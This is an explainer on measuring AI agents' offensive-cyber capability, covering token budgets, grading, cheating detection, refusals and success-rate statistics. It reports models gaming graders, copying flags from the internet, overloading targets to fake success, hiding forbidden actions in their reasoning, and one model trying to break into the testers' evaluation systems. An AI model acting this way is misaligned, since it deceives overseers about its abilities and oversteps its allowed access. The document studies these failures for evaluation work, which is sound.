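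A limit on turns avoids that problem but counts a turn with a page of reasoning the same as one with a single short command, so it favors models that do a lot in each turn. Irregular has used limits of 100 and 1,000 turns on different challenges. Its *When Success Rates Mislead* acknowledges that when an attempt is stopped at a fixed number of turns, the result reflects both the model's capability and an arbitrary cutoff.

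### What counts toward a token budget

Token budgets come closer to measuring the work done, but testers count tokens in different ways. At each turn, the harness typically sends the model the history so far, so the same text can count hundreds of times. Providers often cache this repeated text and charge less for it.

Testers count tokens differently. Suppose an agent takes 500 turns, reading 100,000 tokens and writing 1,000 in each. It reads 50 million tokens in total and writes half a million. AISI's budgets include everything the model reads and writes, so this attempt would count as 50.5 million tokens. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* counts only reasoning and answers, so the total would be half a million. *Agent in a Bottle* counts each written token as two newly read tokens and each cached token as a tenth of one. If 95% of the reading came from the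 cache, the total would be about 8 million.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) counts cached input in full and notes that this choice shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape. A trend can therefore hold under a different counting method, but readers can't interpret a single score "at 10 million tokens" unless the tester says which tokens were counted.

Attempts with the same token budget can differ widely in cost. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt on a range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Comparing models at equal cost might therefore give quite different results.

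### How success grows with the budget

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, dating from August 2024 to February 2026, on the scenarios The Last Ones and Cooling Tower with different token budgets. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, and raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

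The models also improved at a fixed budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, and Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. The 59% gain is probably relative rather than in percentage points, because raising 9.8 by 59% gives about 15.6 steps, close to the average of 16 that AISI reported for Opus 4.6 in April 2026 with 100 million tokens. The best single attempt reached step 22. On Cooling Tower, the most recent of the seven models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps, so a larger budget did not make up for missing skills.

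AISI and Irregular found a similar pattern on narrow tasks. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private task collection. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used a form of compaction. The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while the older ones gained less. Models succeeded at about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

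AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's averaged less than $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. AISI doesn't state how many tasks or attempts it used. It says the samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to give precise success rates, and it couldn't fully separate the harness's contribution from the model's.

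In AISI's data, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. As a formula:

success rate at *B* = success rate at *B*₀ + *g* × log₂(*B* / *B*₀)

Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and gains 6 percentage points each time the budget doubles. A budget of 50 million tokens is 20 times as large, or about 4.3 doublings, so the model would score about 36%. Two testers using these budgets could therefore publish 10% and 36% for the same model on the same tasks without either making a mistake.

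If a rival model scores 24% with 50 million tokens, a reader who compares this with the first tester's 10% will conclude that the rival is better, although it does worse with the same number of tokens. Further gains also take many more tokens. The first model would need about 250 million per attempt to reach 50%.

The formula can hold only over part of the range, because a success rate can't go below zero or above 100%. To check whether a curve has leveled off, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measures the gain between half the maximum budget and the full budget. It counts a gain of less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget as a plateau. The invented model gains 6 points per doubling, or about 20 per tenfold increase, so it is far from a plateau. On AISI's narrow tasks, all 10 models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three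 of five models were still improving as the budget approached 100 million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving at a low level and Mythos Preview at a high one.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) offers an explanation for the steady gains. The researchers compared the time a skilled human needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. They did this for 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks and for 211 software tasks from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The relationship followed a power law:

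tokens needed ≈ *c* × (human time)^*α*

The constant *c* sets the overall level, and the exponent *α* was roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a human 10 times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. If a collection contains tasks of many different lengths, each increase in the budget lets the agent solve another group of them, and the average rises smoothly.

AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. These figures rise faster than the exponent implies. Even with an exponent of 1.0, a 40-hour task needs only 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, which would usually mean tens or hundreds of millions. The exponent seems the better guide, though individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. Human time is also an uncertain measure. AISI puts the attack on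 The Last Ones at 14 hours in its paper on the ranges and at about 20 hours in its other publications.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. None of the models AISI tested completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so all of them would have scored zero completions with 10 million. The budget also affects AISI's estimate of how long a narrow cyber task, measured in human time, a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, this length rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so a small budget can also hide progress between models. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

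Rankings may change less than scores when the token limit changes. When AISI compared open-weight and closed models on its narrow tasks, it matched each open-weight model with the same closed models at both 2.5 million and 50 million tokens.

### Choosing the budget and the number of attempts

AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, at several budgets. The cost per success is high at very small budgets because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The tester gets the most successes for the money at the budget where the cost per success is lowest.

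This is a sensible way to keep costs down, but a tester who wants to know the most a model can do should keep going until the success rate levels off, because some successes come late. The method also doesn't work for a scenario that no attempt has solved, so Irregular recommends stating how much the tester spent before giving up. A failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence that the model can't solve the scenario than a failure after $2.

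*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) raises a different objection to generous budgets, arguing that tests usually measure peak offensive ability, while in practice every step costs money. AISI, however, thinks typical budgets are too small. Reporting results at several budgets would address both concerns, because the low-budget results show what can be done cheaply and the high-budget results show what a well-funded attacker might achieve.

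Extra attempts make an average success rate more precise but don't raise its expected value, whereas they do raise the number of scenarios solved at least once. If a model has a 10% chance on a scenario, it has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in 5 attempts and a 65% chance in 10. Testers don't always give every model the same number of attempts, even within one chart. In one of AISI's charts of narrow tasks, the models up to Claude 4 Opus had 10 attempts each and the later ones had 5.

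A tester with a fixed amount of money also has to choose between many short attempts and a few long ones. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each use as many tokens as one attempt of 100 million, but on The Last Ones the ten short attempts would have produced no completions with any model AISI tested, because each would have stopped well short of 30 million tokens. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found, however, that runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. The full evaluation needed 5 runs of 50 million tokens on each of 107 tasks. At AISI's earlier average of $10 per run, those 535 runs would cost more than $5,000 per model.

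Testers should also record why failed attempts ended. A larger budget might help if most attempts used up the one they had, but it probably wouldn't if the agents gave up or repeated themselves. In AISI's tests without feedback, 34.5% of attempts on a set of command-line tasks ran out of tokens, compared with 1.9% on Humanity's Last Exam.

### The settings a report must state

Many published results leave out the limits. AISI's researchers looked at 61 sources for the benchmarks in their study and found that 69% gave no token budget and 56% didn't state the number of attempts per task. Irregular's report on GPT-6 Astra gives neither for its scenarios. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance in January 2026 that covers the reporting of results, including those for agents, but following it is voluntary. None of the following would give away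 the solution to a private scenario:

- Model: the exact checkpoint, and whether it is the one the public can use.
- Reasoning: the effort setting and any cap on reasoning per call.
- Safeguards: which ones were on or off, and how the testers handled refusals.
- Harness: its name and version, how it manages memory, how many harnesses the testers tried and how they chose the one they reported.
- Tools: the software available to the agent, and any time limit on single commands.
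- Internet access: none, restricted or open.
- Starting position: the agent's network access and login details, and any defenses the testers disabled on the target.
- Information: hints in the prompt, feedback during the attempt, and whether the agent could see its remaining budget.
- Time and turns: the limit on each, or a statement that there was none.
- Token budget: its size, which tokens counted toward it, the success rate at more than one budget, and the share of failed attempts that ran out.
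- Attempts: the number per scenario, and whether it was the same for every model.
- Cost: the average per attempt, and the total spent on each scenario that the agent never solved.

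## Deciding whether an attempt counts as a success

When an attempt ends, the tester has a transcript of what the agent wrote, the commands it ran and the output it got back. The agent may also have submitted a flag and altered the network. The tester uses this evidence to grade the attempt as a success or a failure. Most attempts are easy to grade, but decisions about the doubtful ones can substantially change the published success rate.

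### What automatic checks miss

Yan notes that most cyber benchmarks grade the outcome and not the method. A flag check, for example, can't show how the agent got the flag, which may have come from a published solution or a file that the builder forgot to remove. CAISI had the second problem with Cybench, when agents found a flag accidentally left in a configuration file. Using a new random flag for each attempt stops agents from copying the flag off the internet, but they can still copy the method. Guessing seems to be a minor threat, since every model in CAISI's review of Cybench guessed at flags on at least one task and none guessed right.

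A grader can also inspect the state of the target. In CVE-Bench, a set of tasks based on known vulnerabilities, the grader repeatedly checks whether the agent has caused a particular effect, such as a new file on the server or a server that no longer responds. CAISI found that several models caused the effect without using the vulnerability. In one case, the agent overloaded the server until it went offline.

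Comparing two versions of the target makes this check more specific. *CyberBinGym* (2026), which tests agents on programs without their source code, runs the agent's input on a vulnerable build and a patched one. An input that crashes only the vulnerable build probably uses the flaw that the patch fixed. A whole network has too many possible attack routes to compare versions for every one, but a builder could use the method for single steps.

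A milestone log records progress only along routes the builder foresaw, so an agent that finds another way in may reach the objective with several milestones missing. Milestone scores can also combine attempts. *ExploitBench* (2026) grades progress on flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, with 16 milestones per flaw. According to OpenAI, the score counts every milestone reached in at least one of five attempts. If one attempt reaches milestones 1 to 8 and another reaches 1 to 6, 9 and 10, the score is 10 out of 16, although neither attempt reaches more than 8 milestones.

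### Judges that read the transcript

Someone has to read the transcript to find out which route an agent took. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) made this check part of the definition of success in *ExploitGym*. They gave agents 898 real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers it, and asked for a working exploit. Each target holds a newly generated flag that the agent can reach only by running code it has no right to run. To succeed, the agent must capture the flag, and a judge, which is itself an AI agent, must read the transcript and confirm that the exploit used the intended flaw.

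This rule removed a large share of the apparent successes. The judge accepted 157 of the 226 flags that Claude Mythos Preview captured, 120 of GPT-5.5's 210, and 54 of GPT-5.4's 65. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 8% in flags captured and by 31% in confirmed exploits.

Wang and colleagues checked two AI judges for mistakes by comparing their verdicts with human labels on 58 transcripts. The judge built on GPT-5.5 matched the humans every time. The one built on Claude Opus 4.6 matched them 56 times and wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that humans had rejected, both of which used an unrelated flaw. For most models, both judges scored the results. They agreed on 294 of 313, and people settled the rest. Mythos Preview's results went only to the more lenient Claude Opus 4.6 judge. If that judge wrongly accepted exploits at the same rate as in the comparison, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157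 successes would be wrong. Even at three times that rate, Mythos Preview would still be ahead of GPT-5.5.

### CAISI's review of its old transcripts

In late 2025, CAISI searched transcripts from its earlier tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester implemented it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the agent gets improper access to the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

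CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used several models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that each reviewer received the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of behaviors with examples of what to include and exclude. The reviewers rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case where cheating appeared to have succeeded.

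On the 40 Cybench tasks, GPT-5 used a flag or walkthrough from the internet to solve a challenge three times, and o3 did so once. CAISI found no such case for any other model. Successful cheating occurred in at least 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts and at least 4.8% of those from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. The number of attempts varied between models, so the counts are a poor basis for ranking them. The cheating on CVE-Bench was also concentrated in a few tasks, where several models found shortcuts.

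CAISI's own instructions were partly at fault. It had never told the models not to look up Cybench flags or walkthroughs. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up any additional information about the vulnerability, although it thought downloading the target's source code was reasonable. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its cyber tests now restrict internet access to software packages and approved sites, and CAISI is working to adopt fixes for the loopholes in CVE-Bench. New prompts set out the rules in labeled blocks, including a rule for CVE-Bench that causing the effect without exploiting the vulnerability counts as a failure. CAISI suggests discarding attempts that break the rules if violations are rare, and having a judge mark those attempts as failures if violations are common.

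### UK AISI's count of attempted cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating differently, as taking an action outside the task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. Looking up a Cybench flag under CAISI's old prompt clearly spoiled the measurement, but it is debatable whether it broke a rule. Counts based on the two definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

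AISI had a model monitor the transcripts of five other models on its flag-based cyber tasks. The researchers refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases that people had already identified. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of attempts, out of 475 per model, in which the monitor detected cheating:

- GPT-5.4: 14.1% (67 attempts)
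- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%
- GPT-5.5: 11.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%
- Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8%

These percentages show how often the models tried to cheat, though the monitor may have missed some cases. They don't show how much cheating inflated any score. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results, and as far as it knows, none of those results includes undetected cheating.

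Small differences between the models mean little. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gives AISI's rates as 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15% for GPT-5.5, but the later figures put the two in the opposite order. The gap in those later figures is about six attempts out of 475, which could easily be chance.

To tell whether a model cheated, a reviewer has to read the transcript and check the agent's commands as well as its reasoning. Asking the model isn't enough, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning isn't reliable evidence either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases. AISI thinks that training models not to cheat would be a more fundamental remedy, but developers would have to do that.

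### A correct flag by an unintended route

An unintended route can still be a real attack. In ExploitGym, agents often came across a more useful flaw near the one they were studying and switched to it. More rarely, they decided the given flaw was unusable and searched for a new one. Both take real attacking skill, unlike copying an answer from the internet. A test of one particular flaw should count all three as failures. A scenario with an open objective should accept a different flaw in the target network, because a real attacker would also take the easier way in, but should still reject a copied answer or an attack on the grading software.

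Discarding the attempts that used a forbidden shortcut can raise the success rate. Agents probably take shortcuts most often on tasks they can't otherwise solve, so discarding these attempts removes likely failures. It can also leave the hardest tasks with no data. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

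The safest choice for a headline figure is to count any attempt that used a forbidden shortcut as a failure. This may understate the model's ability, because the agent might have solved the task without the shortcut. The best remedy is to remove the shortcut and run the attempts again.

### Refusals

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which made 10 attempts at each of 71 tasks. One model refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts, so AISI couldn't say whether that model was able to solve the tasks it hadn't tried. Other models made an initial attempt, then declared the task impossible or asked the user for help.

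In a test of capability, testers can either count a refusal as a failure or discard it. Counting it as a failure suits a test of the product that customers use. Discarding it comes closer to measuring skill, but only if the model refuses easy and hard tasks equally often. If it mostly refuses the hard ones, the average over the remaining tasks will be too high. In a different kind of test, a refusal can be the right answer. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) argue in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* that cyber benchmarks have neglected when agents should refuse.

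A tester can also calculate how much refusals could affect the results. ExploitGym recorded 54 successes and 36 refusals for GPT-5.4. Even if the model had solved all 36 tasks it refused, its total of 90 would be below GPT-5.5's 120. GLM-5.1 had 4 successes and 23 refusals, so it could have scored anywhere from 4 to 27. Three other models scored between 7 and 15, so GLM-5.1's rank among the weaker models is unknown.

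An agent that gives up on a task is different from one that refuses it. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it had judged the flaw unexploitable. It succeeded 7 times, while the older Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. Stopping early should count as a failure, because deciding when to persist is part of the work, but a prompt that encourages persistence might change the result.

### Crashes and broken scenarios

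If the tester's equipment crashes, the fair response is to rerun the attempt with the same limits. Dropping it would favor quick successes, because longer attempts have more time to crash. In AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts, those with fewer than 100 messages tended to be successes. If the agent causes the crash, the attempt should normally count as a failure, since otherwise the agent gets another try after a mistake.

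Testers sometimes can't run every task. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks because of infrastructure problems. Irregular ran 197 FrontierCyber challenges with GPT-5.6 Sol and 205 with GPT-5.5, because some devices weren't available. To compare two models fairly, testers should calculate both success rates using only the tasks that both models attempted.

If a scenario turns out to be unsolvable, testers should remove it from the results for every model, including those tested earlier. An agent that submits a correct flag on such a scenario must have got it improperly, unless the scenario was solvable after all. An accidental misconfiguration made one of AISI's tasks impossible, and GPT-5.6 Sol responded by trying to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

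Often nobody knows whether a task is solvable. Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every ExploitGym task, and some of the flaws may not be exploitable. Across all their experiments, agents solved 239 of the 898 tasks. Mythos Preview solved 157, which is 17% of the full set and 66% of those 239. The full set may include impossible tasks, while the 239 exclude any solvable task that was too hard for all the agents.

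### Twenty attempts under three rules

Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at one scenario. Six reach the objective within the rules and seven fail in ordinary ways. The other seven are doubtful. In four, the agent submits the correct flag after taking a forbidden shortcut, in two it refuses, and one ends when the tester's server crashes.

| Rule | Successes | Attempts counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
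| Every correct flag is a success, and all other attempts are failures | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| All seven doubtful attempts are failures | 6 | 20 | 30% |
| All seven doubtful attempts are discarded | 6 | 13 | 46% |

Every row uses the same transcripts. Here, discarding the doubtful attempts rather than accepting every flag lowers the success rate by only four percentage points.

Treating each kind of doubtful attempt separately makes more sense. If the tester counts the shortcuts and refusals as failures and excludes the crashed attempt, the rate is 6 out of 19, or 32%. Excluding the refusals as well makes it 6 out of 17, or 35%. Readers can calculate any of these rates if the tester publishes the number of attempts of each kind. The tester should also choose the rule before seeing the results and apply it to every model, because anyone who chooses afterwards can pick the rate they prefer.

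## Turning attempts into an average success rate

After grading every attempt, the tester knows how many attempts the agent made at each scenario and how many succeeded. There are several ways to combine these counts into one published figure, so a tester could truthfully report 27%, 39% or 75% from the same set of records.

### Averages over attempts and over scenarios

If an agent makes *n* attempts at one scenario and succeeds in *s* of them,

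completion rate = *s* / *n*

Irregular defines the success rate on a single challenge in the same way and gives 22 successes in 100 attempts as an example. A benchmark has several scenarios, so the tester also has to combine their results. With *N* scenarios, *sᵢ* successes in *nᵢ* attempts on scenario *i*, and Σ for the sum over all scenarios, the usual summaries are:

- equal-weight average = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*sᵢ* / *nᵢ*)
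- pooled average = Σ *sᵢ* / Σ *nᵢ*
- solved at least once = the number of scenarios with *sᵢ* ≥ 1

Here is an invented benchmark with four scenarios:

| Scenario | Successes | Attempts | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| B | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| D | 0 | 20 | 0% |

The equal-weight average is (100% + 50% + 5% + 0%) / 4, or 38.8%. The pooled average is 16 successes out of 60 attempts, or 26.7%. The agent solved 3 of the 4 scenarios at least once, which is 75%.

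The pooled average is lower because the agent made twice as many attempts at the two hard scenarios. A tester may want extra attempts at a hard scenario to see whether the agent can complete it at all, but the pooled average then depends on how the tester divided the attempts among scenarios. Another 40 failures on scenario D would lower the pooled average to 16% and leave the equal-weight average unchanged. The two averages are identical if every scenario gets the same number of attempts.

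For a headline figure, weighting every scenario equally is usually better because the weights don't depend on how many attempts testers scheduled for each one. But a scenario with two attempts then counts as much as one with 200, although its completion rate is far less certain.

The rule for ending the attempts also affects the measured success rate. Suppose the true completion rate on a scenario is 10%, and the tester stops at the first success and reports one divided by the number of attempts. Sometimes the agent will succeed on its first or second try and appear to have a rate of 100% or 50%. Over many repetitions, the reported rate will average about 26%. Fixing the number of attempts in advance avoids this bias.

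### Success within *k* attempts

Another common figure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the true completion rate is *p* and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The tester doesn't know *p*, but can estimate pass@k from *n* attempts with *s* successes, as long as *k* is no larger than *n*:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures. Scenario C had one success in 20 attempts. A random group of five attempts includes that success a quarter of the time, so its pass@5 is 25%. Putting the observed 5% success rate into the first formula gives 23%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average.

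Averaged over the four scenarios, pass@5 is 56%, while pass@1, which is the same as the equal-weight average, is 38.8%. The agent's skill is the same in both cases, so a pass@k figure means little unless the tester states *k*.

OpenAI used a related measure on its own cyber ranges. According to its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI ran 16 trials on each of 15 scenarios and counted a scenario as passed if at least one trial succeeded. GPT-5.5 passed 14 scenarios, which the card gives as a "combined pass rate" of 93.33%. Many readers would mistake this for the model's average success rate, which could be anywhere from 5.8%, if it succeeded in just one trial on each of those 14 scenarios, to 93.3%, if it succeeded in every trial on them.

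Rare successes also make the count unstable. On the same ranges, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of the scenarios and the newer GPT-5.4 passed 73%. They differed by a single scenario, which required getting around a firewall. An agent with a true completion rate of 5% on a scenario would pass it in 56% of sets of 16 trials, so two equally good models could easily differ by one scenario.

The wording of a pass@k result can also leave the calculation unclear. For its professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, OpenAI ran 16 attempts per task and recorded "the pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is an attempt). Under the usual formula, a task with one success in 16 attempts would score 75%. But if OpenAI picked the best 12 of the 16, the set would always include the success and the task would score 100%, as would any task solved at least once in 16 attempts.

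Comparing pass@1 with pass@k can show whether an agent's failures are scattered or concentrated on particular tasks. On AISI's expert-level narrow tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% on pass@1 and 90.5% on pass@5. If its chance of success had been two in three on every task, its pass@5 score would have been 99.6%. The actual score was lower because its failures clustered on certain tasks. Extra attempts help more with scattered failures than with tasks the agent can't do.

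Extra attempts also cost money, which a pass@k figure may not show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both pass@1 and pass@4 on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering. For pass@4, it adds up the tokens from all four attempts, so readers can see how many were used to get the higher score.

### Reading "7 of 11" and "28%" together

Irregular's July 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol combines a count of scenarios solved at least once, 7 of 11 (64%), with an average success rate of 28%. Since unsolved scenarios add nothing to an equal-weight average,

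equal-weight average = share of scenarios solved × average completion rate on the solved scenarios

Dividing 28% by 7/11 gives an average success rate of 44% on the seven scenarios the model could solve, so it failed more than half the time even on those. Its success rate may have varied widely between scenarios. The model might have succeeded in 44% of attempts on all seven, or every time on three of them and once in 50 attempts on each of the other four. Both patterns give 28% across all 11 scenarios.

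The 44% figure is based on the assumption that the scenarios had equal weight or the same number of attempts. Irregular's phrase "average success across attempts" suggests a pooled average, but it could also describe an average of the scenarios' completion rates. Irregular's report doesn't give the weighting rule or the number of attempts per scenario, and neither does its description of CyScenarioBench or the summary in OpenAI's system card. Irregular's September report on GPT-6 Astra, which gives that model an average of 59%, also omits them.

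The missing rule could make a large difference. Suppose the 28% is a pooled average and the seven solved scenarios had 10 attempts each. If the four unsolved scenarios had 20 attempts each, the completion rate on the solved ones would be 60%. If the unsolved scenarios had five each, it would be 36%.

If every scenario had the same number of attempts, the rounded figure of 28% means there were at least eight per scenario. With seven or fewer attempts at each of the 11 scenarios, no whole number of successes gives a percentage that rounds to 28%. With eight, 25 successes in 88 attempts give 28.4%. Irregular could settle both questions by publishing the number of successes and attempts for each scenario.

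One website that collects benchmark results states that the scenarios have equal weight, but it is a secondary source. It also lists the count of seven solved scenarios as "7%", which makes the model look far weaker than either 64% or 28% would. Readers can often catch such mistakes by checking whether the numbers are possible together. For example, if an agent solves 7 of 11 scenarios and each has 10 attempts, its average success rate must be between 6.4% and 63.6%.

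Earlier results from the same benchmark show why it helps to have both the count and the average. The last column is a calculation that assumes equal weights:

| Model | Solved at least once | Average success rate | Implied completion rate on solved scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 of 11 | 9% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 11 | 26% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 11 | 28% | 44% |

From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the number of scenarios solved rose by two, while the average success rate nearly tripled. Much of the improvement was in reliability, which the number of scenarios solved doesn't measure.

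The count also stayed at seven from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, although Irregular says GPT-5.6 Sol solved one scenario that GPT-5.5 had not. If the 11 scenarios were the same in both tests, GPT-5.6 Sol must also have failed one that GPT-5.5 had solved. A scenario that a model solves only occasionally can drop out of the count by chance, so this failure would not show that the newer model had lost a skill.

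### Steps completed and attacks finished

All of these figures treat an attempt that fails at the last step like one that fails at the first. To measure progress, testers can count steps:

average steps completed = (1 / *n*) × Σ (steps completed in each attempt)

The sum runs over the *n* attempts at one scenario. In AISI's April 2026 test, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, or 69%. It finished only 3 of its 10 attempts, so the average alone would wrongly suggest that it usually takes over the network.

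The two results together show how far Mythos Preview got in its failed attempts. Its average of 22 steps over 10 attempts makes about 220 steps in total. The three finished attempts account for 96 of them, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or just under 18 each. Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished, averaged 16, so Mythos Preview's failed attempts got only slightly further. About four of the six steps in Mythos Preview's average lead came from the three attempts it finished.

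Small failure rates at each step explain how an agent can make good progress and still rarely finish. If a scenario has *m* steps, each step succeeds with probability *q*, and the steps are independent,

completion rate = *q*^*m*

An agent that succeeds at 97% of steps completes a 32-step attack 38% of the time. At 99% per step it completes 72% of attempts, and at 95% it completes 19%. Raising the completion rate from 3 in 10 attempts to 7 in 10 would take an improvement from about 96.3% to 98.9% per step, which would look minor on a list of individual skills.

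The formula is only a rough guide. An agent with a constant 96.3% chance of completing each step would finish 30% of its attempts, as Mythos Preview did. But it would complete about 18 steps on average, compared with the 22 that AISI measured, and its failed attempts would end after about 12 steps instead of 18. Mythos Preview's failures came later probably because some of the later steps are much harder than the early ones, though with only seven failed attempts, chance may also have played a part.

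Real attempts break the assumption of independence in two more ways. An early mistake can cause later ones, as when an agent misunderstands the state of the network and bases its plan on that. An agent may also notice a failure and try again. If it could retry each failed step once, with the same 97% chance of success at that step, it would complete 97% of attempts rather than 38%. An agent that got better at recovering from mistakes could therefore have a much higher completion rate even if it became no better at any single step.

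Irregular has tried to measure how much the difficulty of steps varies. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scoring system in which the authors of a scenario rate each step, usually from 0 to 10, according to how hard it would be for a person. They combine the ratings as follows:

scenario score = *o* / 5 + ln(Σ *e*^(*cᵢ*) − (*m* − 1))

Here *cᵢ* is the score of step *i*, *m* is the number of steps, and *o* is a separate score for planning and coordinating the whole operation. Because of the exponential, the hardest steps largely determine the result. Subtracting *m* − 1 ensures that steps with a score of zero add nothing.

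For example, Irregular scores a ten-step simulated attack based on the documented methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. Moving to a second machine scores 3.4, and collecting data there scores 0.8. In the sum inside the logarithm, the first step adds about 29 and the second about 1. The two hardest of the ten steps account for roughly half of the total, so an agent could complete most of the steps and still leave much of the difficult work undone.

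Steps have no standard size, so the average number of steps completed is most useful for comparing agents on the same scenario, especially when none of them finishes it.

### How much ten attempts can tell

Even on one scenario, an observed completion rate is only an estimate. An agent that would finish half of a very large number of attempts could easily finish 3 or 7 of its first 10. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For a small number of attempts, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

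(*p* + *z*² / 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + *z*² / 4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*² / *n*)

In this formula, *p* is the observed rate *s* / *n*, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts give an interval from 11% to 60%. GPT-5.6 Sol later finished The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval from 40% to 89%.

These 20 attempts don't by themselves establish a difference between the two models. The intervals around the 30% and 70% completion rates overlap. If the models had the same true completion rate and finished 10 of their 20 combined attempts, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 in either direction would occur about 18% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol is probably the better model on this range, though the result for Mythos Preview came from an early checkpoint.

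A hundred attempts with the same 30% success rate would narrow the first interval to 22–40%. Precision improves with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving the interval's width takes about four times as many. Few testers will pay for hundreds of attempts on a range where one can cost $85.

The Wilson interval also works when an agent never succeeds. GPT-5.6 Sol finished none of its 10 attempts at Doing Life, so its interval runs from 0% to 28%. The simpler method in many textbooks, which adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), would give 0% with no uncertainty. Ten failures are good evidence that a model doesn't succeed reliably, but they can't rule out a success rate of one in five.

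Simple symmetric margins can be unreliable near 100% as well. GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% on AISI's expert tasks, with a margin of ± 12.9 percentage points, which puts the upper end at 103.4%. OpenAI's card doesn't explain how AISI calculated the margin, but both this margin and the one for GPT-5.4 (71.4% ± 19.8%) match the standard formula for 21 tasks, with each task counted as one observation. If AISI used this method, it was right to use the number of tasks as its sample size rather than the larger number of attempts.

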